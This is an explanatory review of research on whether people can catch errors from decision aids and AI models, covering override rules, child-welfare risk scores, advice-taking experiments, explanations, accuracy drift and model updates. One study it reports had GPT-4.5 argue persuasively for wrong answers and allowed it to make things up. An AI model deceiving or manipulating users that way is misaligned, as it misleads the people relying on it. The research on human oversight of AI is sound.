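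## Checking the aid's answer and explanation against one's own knowledge

A person who knows something about a case can compare their own view of it with the aid's answer. If the two conflict, at least one is wrong, and the person may take the conflict as a sign that the aid is outside its competence. Unlike judging an answer by its tone or length, this check uses evidence that doesn't come from the aid. But it can't catch an error that the person and the aid share, and it raises a false alarm whenever the person is wrong and the aid is right.

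### The broken-leg argument

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of when to override a formula in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Suppose a formula is very good at predicting whether a man will go to the movies, and someone learns that he has just broken his leg. The formula has no input for broken legs, so a sensible person ignores its prediction. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) note in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* that users of real aids, too, often have information that the model doesn't use. For example, a doctor who knows that a chest X-ray is an infant's has such information if the program reads only the image.

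In *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust argued that people who are allowed to override a formula do so too often, and spoil more correct predictions than they fix. In one study they cite, by Leli and Filskov, clinicians diagnosed progressive brain dysfunction from intelligence tests. A statistical rule got 83% of new cases right. Experienced clinicians got 58% right on their own and 75% when they also saw the rule's conclusion. Inexperienced clinicians went from 63% to 68%, so both groups would have done better by copying the rule.

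The clinicians worked from the same test results as the rule, however, so they had no decisive fact, like the broken leg, that the rule lacked. The study shows that people override too often when they have nothing to add. A broken leg is also an unusually good reason for an exception, since nobody doubts that the leg is broken or that it will keep the man at home. Most reasons for doubting an aid are weaker on both counts. A clinician may feel that a patient "doesn't seem like" a case of brain disease, for example, without knowing how often that feeling is right.

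### How much a clash reveals

How seriously to take a clash depends on how accurate the person is. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the person is right with probability *a*, the aid is right with probability *m*, and their errors are unrelated. They clash when exactly one of them is right, so the chance that the aid is the one in error is

a(1 − m) / [a(1 − m) + m(1 − a)]

For an aid that is right 75% of the time, this gives:

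| Person's own accuracy on such cases | Chance the aid is wrong if they clash | Chance the aid is wrong if they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 33% | 18% |
| 70% | 44% | 13% |
| 80% | 57% | 8% |
| 95% | 86% | 2% |

If the person does better than guessing, a clash makes an error by the aid more likely than the usual 25%. But the aid is more likely to be wrong than right only if the person is more accurate than the aid on cases of that kind. Someone who is right 70% of the time and overrides the aid at every clash ends up with their own answers, and would do better to follow the aid, which is right 75% of the time. The broken leg belongs in the bottom row because the person has good reason to be nearly certain about this case, even if they are usually less accurate than the formula.

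The table makes agreement look more reassuring than it is if the person and the aid find the same cases hard, because they will then often make the same mistake. When a question has many possible answers, two unrelated errors will rarely match, so agreement is more reassuring, but disagreement may mean that both are wrong.

### Child-welfare workers and a faulty risk score

The best evidence that people can catch an aid's errors in real work comes from a software fault. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its child-welfare hotline staff a tool that scores each call from 1 to 20 based on the risk that a child will later be placed outside the home or be the subject of another call. The worker decides whether to "screen in" the call, which sends a social worker to investigate. If the predicted risk of placement is 18 or higher, the tool labels the call a mandatory screen-in,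 and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to turn it down.

The county later found that some database queries had been returning zeros instead of the correct values, so the tool had shown some wrong scores. Most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what workers had seen and done. They left out calls that the law required the county to investigate and calls about families already under investigation, since workers had no choice about those. That left 11,802 calls, with 27,575 records of individual children.

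Workers did not simply follow the displayed scores. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. The investigations mostly supported their decisions. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the screened-in calls whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the other screened-in calls in that range.

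Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They were less likely to screen in a call with an exaggerated score only when the displayed score was among the highest. They screened in 66% of all calls that carried the mandatory label and 57% of those that carried it by mistake. They therefore rejected 43% of the mistaken labels (the hit rate) and 34% of all labels. The false-alarm rate, the share of correct labels they rejected, must be below 34%. It would be about 32% if a fifth of the labels were mistaken and 25% if half were. Not every rejection of a correct label was an error, because workers were also supposed to consider what the caller said, recent investigations and the county's resources.

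The workers had unusually good information for checking the score. They heard the allegation itself, which the tool did not use. They could also look up the family's records in the county's data system, where the history that the tool had misread as zero was still correct. Many had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all of this probably helped, and question whether workers hired after the tool arrived would do as well.

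Workers could have produced these results without noticing that any score was wrong. A worker might read the records, form an estimate on the same 20-point scale, average it with the displayed score and screen in anything above 15. This would correct many of the tool's errors. For example, if the worker's own estimates were right, a call with a displayed score of 13 and a correct score of 18 would average 15.5, and the worker would screen it in, but would turn down a call whose displayed score of 13 was correct. The tool displayed neither its reasons nor its inputs, and De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have discovered the fault if it had shown them the inputs.

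Workers might also have corrected the errors by ignoring the tool. Among calls that deserved the mandatory label, they screened in about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. Yet the tool's arrival did change their decisions, raising the share of these calls they screened in from 58% to 71%. If the displayed score made little difference, something else must explain part of the rise, and perhaps workers began to study the records more closely.

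A fault in the input data is also an easier problem than a gap in the model's knowledge. The correct score was available in principle, and workers could see the facts it should have been based on. When a model has learned a wrong relationship, as the Michigan sepsis model had once the pandemic began, correct records don't reveal the error to someone who believes in that relationship too.

### Giving up a right answer

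People with less experience and no records to consult often drop a correct view when an aid contradicts it. In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) asked 175 adults which of two similar animals a photograph showed, such as a leopard or a jaguar, and which of two photographed crowds was larger. The advice came from real image models, and the researchers chose the questions so that half of it was wrong.

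| | Animals | Crowds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without advice | 58.7% | 71.9% |
| Wrong advice that people rejected (hit rate) | 21.9% | 35.4% |
| Right advice that people rejected (false-alarm rate) | 9.3% | 9.6% |

People who saw no advice did about equally well on questions where the hidden advice was right and those where it was wrong, so the wrong-advice questions were no harder in themselves. Seeing the wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 36 percentage points on both the crowd and animal tasks. At least half of the people who would have judged the crowds correctly, and about three fifths of those who would have identified the animal, must have given up the right answer.

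Participants still rejected wrong advice about three times as often as right advice (28.7% against 9.5% over both tasks). With two possible answers, rejecting wrong advice always gains a right answer and rejecting right advice always loses one. At these rates, overriding the aid improves accuracy only if the aid is right less than about 75% of the time. The image models were right on 72–93% of the pictures from which the researchers drew their questions, so for most of these tasks people would have been right more often if they had accepted all the advice. This assumes that the rejection rates would stay the same with a more typical mix of right and wrong advice.

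Suresh and colleagues made half of the wrong advice look suspect. Either the photograph was dark, blurry or distorted, or the model had given both animals very low and nearly equal probabilities. In the animal task, people rejected 28.4% of the suspect advice and 15.4% of the wrong advice that looked normal. In the crowd task, the figures were 40.6% and 30.3%. Since all the right advice came with normal-looking pictures and outputs, the experiment can't show how much right advice people would have rejected because of a dark photograph.

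The participants could also watch short videos about the model's design, training data, accuracy and output for the picture. The videos made people follow the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. After watching the video that showed the low probabilities, some people with strong mathematical skills rejected more of the suspect advice, while people with weaker skills rejected less of it. Most of these differences were too small to rule out chance, but they suggest that people need to know what a low probability means before they can use it as a cue.

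### Judging used-car prices with GPT-5.1

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested 240 people in Germany and Austria on used-car prices, a subject many of them knew something about. All had bought or evaluated a used car, but none did so for a living. Each person saw 16 listings with photographs, specifications and an asking price, and decided whether the price was reasonable or too high. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had already given a verdict on every listing, and three car experts had supplied the correct answers. The researchers selected the listings so that GPT-5.1's verdict was right 75% of the time.

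People overrode the verdict in 30.5% of all trials. In 20.8% of trials they overrode a right verdict, and in 9.7% a wrong one. Since right verdicts made up 75% of trials and wrong ones 25%, the rates are

false-alarm rate = 20.8 / 75 ≈ 28%

hit rate = 9.7 / 25 ≈ 39%

The hit rate is only 1.4 times the false-alarm rate. With this mix of right and wrong verdicts, it would have to be more than three times as high for overriding to improve accuracy. People got about 64% of the listings right, 11 percentage points less than if they had always accepted the verdict. Of their overrides, 32% corrected an error, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen which trials to override at random.

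The buyers' own knowledge helped them find errors, but only slightly. The study does not show how well they judged prices alone, because everyone saw the aid's verdicts and nobody had to give an estimate before seeing them. Some buyers may have compared the verdict with their own estimate, while others may have used it to form one. Buyers who knew more about cars rejected more of the wrong verdicts, which is consistent with knowledge helping them check, but the sample was too small to estimate how many more.

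### Trusting an aid because it agrees

People also trust an aid more after it has agreed with them. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, studied this with real data from speed dates. Participants read about two people and their date and predicted whether one of them wanted to see the other again. Then they saw a model's prediction and gave a final answer. They did the first 20 tasks without learning whether they or the model had been right.

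A pilot study had picked out these 20 tasks as ones about which people felt confident. Most people were right on 14 of them and wrong on six. This allowed the researchers to set the predictions of three models that were equally accurate but agreed with people to different degrees:

| | Agrees with most people on | Right where most people are right | Right where most people are wrong | Total right |
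|---|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 20 of 20 | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 | 14 of 20 |
| Medium agreement | 14 of 20 | 11 of 14 | 3 of 6 | 14 of 20 |
| Low agreement | 8 of 20 | 8 of 14 | 6 of 6 | 14 of 20 |

All participants then did the same ten tasks, on which people tended to be unsure, and all three models gave the same predictions. The 301 participants followed those predictions more often if the model had agreed with them before, whether the predictions were right or wrong. They also rated the high-agreement model as more accurate, more competent and easier to understand, although it had repeated all six of the majority's confident mistakes, which the low-agreement model had corrected.

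Agreement with a person's own answers can provide some evidence of a model's accuracy. If the person's errors and the model's are unrelated, the expected rate of agreement on two-answer questions is (1 − *a*) + (2*a* − 1)*m*, where *a* is the person's accuracy and *m* is the model's. This rate rises with the model's accuracy as long as the person does better than guessing, but it can rise slowly. A person whose confident answers are right 70% of the time should agree with a 50%-accurate model on 50% of tasks and with an 80%-accurate model on 62%. Over 20 tasks, chance alone moves the rate of agreement by about 11 points in either direction, so the person could easily mistake one model for the other. If the errors are related, agreement can be misleading, because a model trained on human judgments may have learned the same mistakes its users make.

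Telling people how accurate the model had been largely removed the effect. In a second experiment, 466 people did the same kind of tasks and learned after the first 20 that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. After that, the model's accuracy affected how much they relied on it, but their earlier agreement with it had no clear effect. Lu and Yin warn that people who know the model's accuracy might stop learning from individual disagreements with it.

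A third experiment varied how confident people were when they agreed or disagreed with the model. Confident disagreements reduced later reliance among people who had also been confident when they agreed, but made no clear difference among those who had mostly agreed with the model on tasks they were unsure about. A user with little confidence in their own answers may therefore not take even an obvious mistake as a warning. The comparison includes 308 of the 402 participants, because the researchers had to leave out people who had agreed with the model unusually often.

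People respond similarly when an aid's separate answers about the same thing agree. Mishra and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to judge each car three times: from the photographs, from the specifications and from both together. Some participants saw all three verdicts and others saw only the combined one. The researchers balanced the listings so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the other two agreed with each other, so agreement between those two was no evidence that the combined verdict was right.

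When the photograph and specification verdicts agreed, showing them made people less likely to reject the combined verdict, whether it was wrong (25.0% rejected, down from 37.5%) or right (20.0%, down from 29.2%). When the two disagreed, showing them had almost no effect. Mishra and colleagues suggest that people may have treated the verdicts as two independent opinions, although both came from the same model and could share its errors. Disagreement did not predict errors in this experiment, so people lost nothing by ignoring it. Even if it had, they might not have learned to use it, because they never found out which verdicts were correct.

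### Whether an explanation exposes a mistake

An explanation gives people more to check. If an aid prices an apartment at $1.5 million and lists how much each feature contributed, a buyer might spot a contribution that makes no sense. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this idea in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the selling prices of New York City apartments with the help of a simple model.

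The model multiplied each feature by a fixed amount and added up the results. It added $350,000 for each bathroom, which works for ordinary apartments but not for one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model priced that apartment at $1.5 million, including $1.05 million for the bathrooms. The researchers had invented the apartment, so it had no real selling price, but they were confident that this was far too much. All participants could see the number of bathrooms, the floor area, and the model's prediction, but only some saw the amounts that the model used.

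People who saw the amounts were worse at correcting the price, though the researchers had expected them to be better. In the first experiment, those who saw the simplest version of the model in full gave an average estimate of $1.48 million, almost the same as the model's. People who saw only the prediction moved further away from it. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result.

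Having any model also made people less accurate on unusual apartments. The model also overpriced a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People with a model estimated its price more accurately than the model did, but less accurately than people without one. The model helped people price ordinary apartments, though they would have been even more accurate if they had copied its predictions.

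Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself. Participants in the first two experiments had also first guessed what the model would predict, and those who could see how the model worked guessed accurately. Their guess stayed on the screen and may have moved their own estimate closer to the model's price.

The third experiment changed the order by having its 999 participants price all twelve apartments before they saw anything of the model, and then revise their prices. This time, people who saw how the model worked were no worse at correcting its mistakes than people who did not. In the fourth experiment, a message that pointed out the strange mix of bedrooms and bathrooms also removed the difference. Both results fit the idea that people have to notice what is odd about a case before an explanation can help them, or at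 least before it stops doing harm. They don't show that pricing first makes people better at catching errors overall, because the researchers compared the two ways of presenting the model only within each experiment, not across experiments.

A small apartment with three bathrooms is close to a "broken-leg" case, where a person can see an unusual fact that should make them doubt the model's prediction. The number of bathrooms was visible, and anyone who has lived in an apartment could see why it mattered. If seeing all of the model's arithmetic did not help people there, it seems unlikely to help with subtler errors. But the participants were ordinary people recruited online, and a real-estate agent might have recognized at once that $350,000 for a third bathroom was absurd.

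Written explanations had a milder effect in the used-car experiment. People accepted 74.6% of the right verdicts with explanations and 69.9% without them. They rejected 37.7% of the wrong verdicts with explanations and 40.0% without them, a difference that could easily be chance. The explanations raised overall accuracy because people followed the aid more and it was usually right, but they did not clearly help people tell right verdicts from wrong ones. Mishra and colleagues point out that the explanations described how the model had reached its verdict but added no evidence about the car. A buyer who doubted the verdict therefore had nothing new to compare with the listing.

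Explanations of image models are usually heatmaps, like those that helped researchers find shortcuts in the COVID-19 models. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo and colleagues tested whether such maps help people recognize a faulty model. Participants judged dog-breed classifiers, some of them deliberately made faulty, and relied mainly on whether the predicted breed looked right. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues found explanation methods especially unreliable when a model depended on something a person wouldn't think to look for, such as a slight blur. People can check a predicted breed because they know what a beagle looks like, but few know what a heatmap from a working model should look like.

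Heatmaps did little to help clinicians resist a biased model's advice in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023). In the study, 457 hospital clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without an aid, they were right 73.0% of the time. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw advice from a deliberately biased model, which might diagnose pneumonia simply because a patient was old. It fell by 9.1 points when the advice came with heatmaps that highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray, and the difference between the two declines could be due to chance.

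## Noticing that an aid's accuracy has fallen over time

An aid can become less accurate after its users have learned to trust it, because the patients, the equipment or the model itself has changed. Each case may still look normal. To detect the decline from the aid's answers, users have to find that errors have become more common, and they may have to check many answers before they have strong evidence of this.

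### How many checked answers it takes

Suppose an aid's accuracy falls from 90% to 75%. Each answer that a user checks is evidence for or against the fall. A right answer is 0.75/0.90, or 0.83, times as likely if accuracy has fallen as if it hasn't. A wrong answer is 0.25/0.10, or 2.5, times as likely. Multiplying these ratios over all the checked answers gives the strength of the evidence, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. If accuracy really has fallen, each checked answer adds on average

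0.75 × ln(0.75/0.90) + 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.10) ≈ 0.092

Evidence of 20 to 1 has a logarithm of about 3.0, so it takes about 32 checked answers. A user who started out thinking that a fall had a 10% chance would then put the chance at 69%. If the user finds out the truth in only one case in ten, 32 checked answers take about 320 cases. Smaller falls take much longer to detect:

| Accuracy falls from 90% to | Checked answers for 20-to-1 evidence | Cases, if the user checks one in ten |
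|---|---|---|
| 85% | 245 | 2,450 |
| 75% | 32 | 320 |
| 60% | 10 | 100 |
| 50% | 6 | 60 |

These are averages, and results vary a lot by chance. If accuracy has fallen to 75%, there is a 15% chance that 32 checked answers will include five or fewer errors, which would be evidence that accuracy has not changed.

The calculation also assumes that the user knows the old accuracy and starts counting at the right moment. Someone who judges the aid by its whole history will see a smaller drop. If the aid got 450 of its first 500 answers right and 24 of the next 32, its overall accuracy has fallen only from 90% to 89%.

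A fall in accuracy that affects only some cases is harder to see in the overall record. If accuracy drops to 60% on a fifth of cases and stays at 90% on the rest, the overall figure is 84%, and a user would have to check about 174 answers to detect the change. A user who knew which cases to watch would have to check only about ten of those.

### How people use an accuracy record

People respond to evidence about an aid's accuracy, but they don't necessarily use it to detect a decline. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019), 1,994 people predicted the outcomes of 40 real speed dates with a model's help. Some read beforehand that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data, and others read nothing about its accuracy. After 20 dates, everyone learned their own score and the model's,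 which was always 80%.

Before seeing the scores, people followed the model more often if its stated accuracy was high. Stated accuracy mattered much less afterwards, when it explained 0.7% of the variation in agreement with the model, down from 3.6%.

People who had read that the model was 95% accurate and then learned that the true figure was 80% followed it more, as did every other group. They did so despite fairly strong evidence that the model was worse than advertised, since 16 right answers out of 20 are about 16 times as likely if its true accuracy is 80% as if it is 95%.

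Yin and colleagues think that people mostly compared the model's score with their own. Only 3.4% of participants had done at least as well as the model, so following it more was sensible. But people can't detect a fall in accuracy this way until the aid does worse than they do. In a second experiment with 757 people, some learned that the model had been right only 55% of the time. For them, the model's stated accuracy had no clear effect on how often they followed it. Those who had been told it was 90% accurate did not follow it more after seeing this result, even if they had scored below 55% themselves, so a large enough gap between stated and observed accuracy seems to count against an aid.

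*When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) added a third indicator, the model's confidence in each prediction. Its 1,224 participants saw a stated accuracy of 60% or 90%, and confidence that was always low (50–80%) or always high (80–100%). After 20 dates, they learned that the model had been right 55% or 95% of the time. For the next 20 dates, every model made the same predictions, 80% of which were right, and participants received no further feedback.

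| Indicator | Effect on belief that predictions were right | Effect on switching to the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Higher confidence | 0.56 | No clear effect |
| Higher stated accuracy | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Higher observed accuracy | 0.45 | 0.75 |

The effects are differences between group averages, measured in standard deviations. Observed accuracy had by far the largest effect on what people did, although it was based on only 20 predictions. People who had seen the model get 95% right still switched to its answers more often than people who had seen 55%, even after its accuracy had fallen to 80%. The experiment compared generally confident models with generally unconfident ones, so it doesn't show whether people would notice one model becoming less confident.

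### Relying on an aid without learning the answers

Users of language models often ask about things they don't know and never learn whether the answer was right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much this matters. Students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers instructed the model to argue for a particular answer, which on the first four questions was either always right or always wrong. On the fifth, the model argued against a correct answer that the student had been about 95% sure of.

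Half of the 420 students learned the correct answer after each question. Some students had no conversation and only saw a one-line message giving the model's answer. The table shows how many gave up their correct answer to the fifth question:

| | After four right answers from the AI | After four wrong answers from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
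| One-line message, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line message, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, students trusted an AI that had been wrong every time about as much as one that had been right every time. With feedback, four outcomes were enough to create a large difference in trust. But students who had confirmed that the AI was right on all four questions were also the most likely to follow its wrong answer on the fifth. Users are in the same position when a reliable aid has just become less accurate.

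In an earlier experiment without feedback, students did report that the always-wrong AI made more errors than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). But they followed it about as often on the last question (89% against 90%), so they may have suspected a problem without acting on it. These results probably understate what people can notice in ordinary use. Jones and colleagues chose the first four questions so that each student had been wrong on half of them and the AI disagreed with the student on half, which made agreement useless as a cue. They also told the model to be persuasive and allowed it to make things up.

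The AI in these experiments was good or bad from the start, but *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) describes an aid that got worse partway through a task. In rounds 11 to 20, 69.6% of people's final moves were advantageous. After the aid got worse, the share fell to 20.8% over the next five rounds, then rose to 32.8% over the five after that. The moves people chose before they saw the advice showed no comparable drop, so the bad advice hurt their final choices. The partial recovery doesn't directly measure whether people noticed the change, because a person can stop trusting an aid and still not find a better move.

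People can also think an aid is inaccurate for reasons unrelated to its results. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), participants who gave feedback to help improve a system thought it was less accurate than those who gave none, whether or not its accuracy had changed.

### Who noticed the change in sepsis alerts

Nurses at the University of Michigan Hospital reported a problem with its sepsis model before the hospital paused the model's alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. The model scored each patient's risk of developing sepsis in the next six hours from 0 to 100, and a score of 6 set off an alert. In the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Karandeep Singh, who headed the committee that oversaw the model, says that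 nurses reported alerts at levels that "felt untenable".

The nurses judged by the number of alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* found that daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, even though the hospitals had far fewer patients. A rise in alerts is much easier to detect than a fall in accuracy, because nobody has to find out which patients had sepsis. When the share of patients with an alert rises from 9% to 21%, observing about 45 patients for a day each is enough to give 20-to-1 evidence of a change. In practice it takes somewhat more, because many of the same patients are there the next day.

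But a surge in alerts doesn't prove that the aid has become less accurate, and the study did not measure the model's accuracy. Singh and his colleagues point out that even correct alerts can be a burden when staff are overstretched. Nurses will also notice too many alerts sooner than too few. A model that reports too few cases, like the one that reported one edema case in 121 at Stanford, produces no excess alerts for them to complain about.

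Checking whether alerts turn out to be correct can be a slow way to notice that a model's accuracy has fallen. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* describes a model that raised six false alerts for every true one at its chosen threshold, so that 14.5% of alerts were correct. Because false alerts are normal for such a model, one more is almost no evidence that its accuracy has fallen. If the share of correct alerts fell to 10%, staff would need to follow up about 330 alerts to have 20-to-1 evidence of the change.

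### Changes that clinicians can look for

Clinicians may do better to watch for the causes of a decline than to wait for its results. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* advises them to note when a model's predictions clash with their own judgment, and to keep asking whether anything about their practice is unusual or has recently changed. It lists the changes to look for:

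| Kind of change | What may be new |
|---|---|
| Technology | Scanners, lab tests and other devices; ways of coding or recording data; records software |
| Population and setting | Patient groups; type of clinic; treatments; how common a disease is; season; new diseases and other unexpected events |
| Behavior | Payment incentives; reasons why patients seek care; clinical routines; definitions of diseases; staff's reliance on the AI itself |

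Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, in *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, document examples of most of these. The specificity of a skin cancer diagnosis program (the share of harmless lesions it correctly cleared) changed by up to 40% depending on whether a doctor had drawn on the skin with a surgical marker. A model that predicted rheumatoid arthritis outcomes had an AUC of 0.91 at a university hospital and 0.74 at a public one.

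Some of these changes are obvious to staff, such as a new scanner or a merger that brings in rural patients, but others are almost invisible. One model that predicted deaths in intensive care suddenly became less accurate when the hospital replaced its data software, because the new software recorded identical measurements slightly differently. A nurse would have seen the same patients and the same readings. Finlayson and colleagues therefore want a hospital committee to monitor the data and the model's accuracy, with an easy way for staff to report concerns. Their list is expert advice, and the letter includes no test of how many failures it would help clinicians catch. It may help most by showing them where to check, since ten answers from the affected group can reveal a problem that would take 174 answers from all patients to find.

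### How an update can break what users have learned

An aid's overall accuracy can also rise while its accuracy falls on the cases where a user relies on it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, imagine a doctor whose aid predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to the hospital. After a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients. If she trusted the old version only on elderly patients and decided the other cases herself, its errors in those other cases did no harm. The new version makes fewer errors, but it makes them on elderly patients, for whom she doesn't check its predictions.

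The researchers tested this in an online game in which players sorted 150 objects as defective or not. An AI called Marvin gave advice that was right 80% of the time. Players earned 4 cents for accepting right advice and lost 16 for accepting wrong advice. They could instead press a button that always found the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting all of the advice would earn zero on average, so players could profit only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares. They saw the result after every object.

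Halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For some players, the new version made errors only on objects that the old one had also got wrong, such as small blue squares. These players earned more than they would have without the update. For others, the new version failed on objects that the old one had got right, and they did worse than players whose Marvin had stayed at 80%. They had to learn again which objects it got wrong, which cost them money even though they got immediate feedback on every choice. A doctor who learns only some outcomes, months later, would take much longer to relearn an aid's errors.

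Bansal and colleagues measure the compatibility of an update as the share of cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right. They trained models to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in the hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. Compatibility ranged from 40% to 76%, although the model trained on more examples always had the higher AUC. Most real updates add less new data than this, so they may cause fewer new errors.

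Developers can reduce the problem by changing what they train the new model to minimize:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old model got right

A larger λ penalizes new errors more heavily. In the researchers' tests, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility made the new model noticeably less accurate.

Users of language models also have to adjust when a model is replaced. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4.5, the model that Jones and colleagues used, and someone who had learned its weak spots can't assume that a successor has the same ones. Testing each new version on questions with known answers reveals a decline sooner, because the user can check every answer. A fall from 90% to 75% would then take about 32 questions to detect instead of 320 ordinary cases. A question that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong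 may also show where the new version is weaker, though asking it more than once helps, since answers can vary.

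## How people and aids perform together on out-of-distribution cases

Testing an aid on questions with known answers measures how accurate it is by itself. A court or hospital also needs to know how accurate its staff are when they use the aid, especially on cases unlike the aid's training data. Ideally, the two would achieve complementary performance, meaning that a person with the aid does better than either would alone. If the aid is less accurate on unfamiliar cases, it is easier to outperform, so complementary performance might even be more likely there, provided that people don't find those cases harder too.

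### Doubts about rule-based aids

In the 1980s many aids were expert systems, programs that applied rules based on specialists' knowledge. Woods (1985) described a typical one in *Cognitive Technologies*. The user entered data when prompted, the program produced a solution, and the user accepted or overrode it. Designers judged such a program by whether its solutions were usually correct, which left the user to filter out the bad ones.

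Woods doubted that this arrangement would work. He asked how much expertise a user would need to recognize a wrong answer or a problem the machine couldn't handle. Users might notice that an answer looked odd for that type of problem, or remember that the machine usually failed in such situations, but researchers knew very little about how well people could do either. The user was also responsible for the outcome but could in practice only accept or reject the machine's solution. Some users might reject every solution, and others might never dare to override the machine.

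One of his examples is a program that lays out the wiring of a computer chip but leaves five wires unconnected. The engineer has to finish the job without knowing why the program put anything where it did, and so has to rethink the whole layout. The engineer can at least see from the unconnected wires that the program has failed, whereas a wrong diagnosis gives no such sign.

Woods was arguing from design principles, but he and two colleagues soon observed technicians using an expert system to diagnose faulty equipment (Roth, Bennett and Woods, 1987, *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*). Some situations were outside the system's competence, and the technicians needed their own knowledge to deal with them.

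### Young defendants and short biographies

With a machine-learning model, researchers can create unfamiliar cases deliberately by leaving one group out of the training data. Liu and colleagues did this for three tasks:

- In the pretrial task (ICPSR), people predicted whether a defendant released before trial would be rearrested or fail to appear in court. The model had learned only from defendants aged 25 or over, so younger ones were unfamiliar.
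- In the reoffending task (COMPAS), people predicted whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years. Defendants under 26 were unfamiliar.
- In the biography task (BIOS), people read a short online biography and chose the person's profession from five options, such as surgeon or teacher. Biographies of fewer than 281 characters were unfamiliar.

The researchers recruited 1,296 people online for each task. Everyone judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases, drawn at random from a pool of 360. One group of 216 had no help. Two groups studied the model's predictions and explanations on a few examples and then judged the cases without it. The other three also saw a prediction and an explanation for every case. Some explanations were interactive, so participants could change a defendant's age or delete a word from a biography and see how the prediction changed.

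| Task | People alone, familiar | AI alone, familiar | People alone, unfamiliar | AI alone, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial (ICPSR) | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Biography (BIOS) | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

The AI did worse on unfamiliar cases in every task. The drops are probably larger than usual, because the researchers chose the left-out cases to maximize the difference. People alone also did worse on the young defendants, where they were only slightly better than guessing (50%), but did better on the short biographies.

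On familiar cases, people who saw the AI's predictions were less accurate than the AI alone in all three tasks. They were also less accurate than the AI on unfamiliar biographies. On unfamiliar defendants they did about as well as the AI, and some groups were slightly more accurate, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The gap between people and the AI was generally smaller on unfamiliar cases, but the experiments showed no complementary performance.

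Help from the AI made people more accurate at judging biographies. In the pretrial and reoffending tasks, no form of help significantly changed their accuracy on familiar or unfamiliar defendants.

### Why a smaller gap need not mean recognition

Liu and colleagues had expected people to be better at spotting the AI's mistakes on unfamiliar cases, and a smaller gap seems to fit that. But the gap can shrink even if people treat every case alike. Suppose a task has two possible answers, the AI is right with probability *m*, and a person rejects a share *h* of its wrong answers (the hit rate) and a share *f* of its right ones (the false-alarm rate). Together they are right with probability

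m(1 − f) + (1 − m)h

Suppose a person rejects 40% of the AI's wrong answers (*h*) and 25% of its right ones (*f*), whether or not the case is familiar. If the AI were as accurate as in the pretrial task, this person would get 63.9% of familiar cases right, 4.5 points less than the AI alone. On unfamiliar cases they would get 59.3% right, 4.3 points more than the AI. They would go from doing worse than the AI to doing better without noticing anything about the cases, because the ratio of *h* to *f* needed to beat the AI falls from 2.2 to 1.2 as its accuracy falls from 68.4% to 55.0%.

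People who had no help also did better relative to the AI on unfamiliar cases. In the pretrial task, they were 7.5 points less accurate than the AI on familiar defendants and 0.9 points more accurate on unfamiliar ones. They never saw the AI's predictions, so this change can't have come from catching its mistakes.

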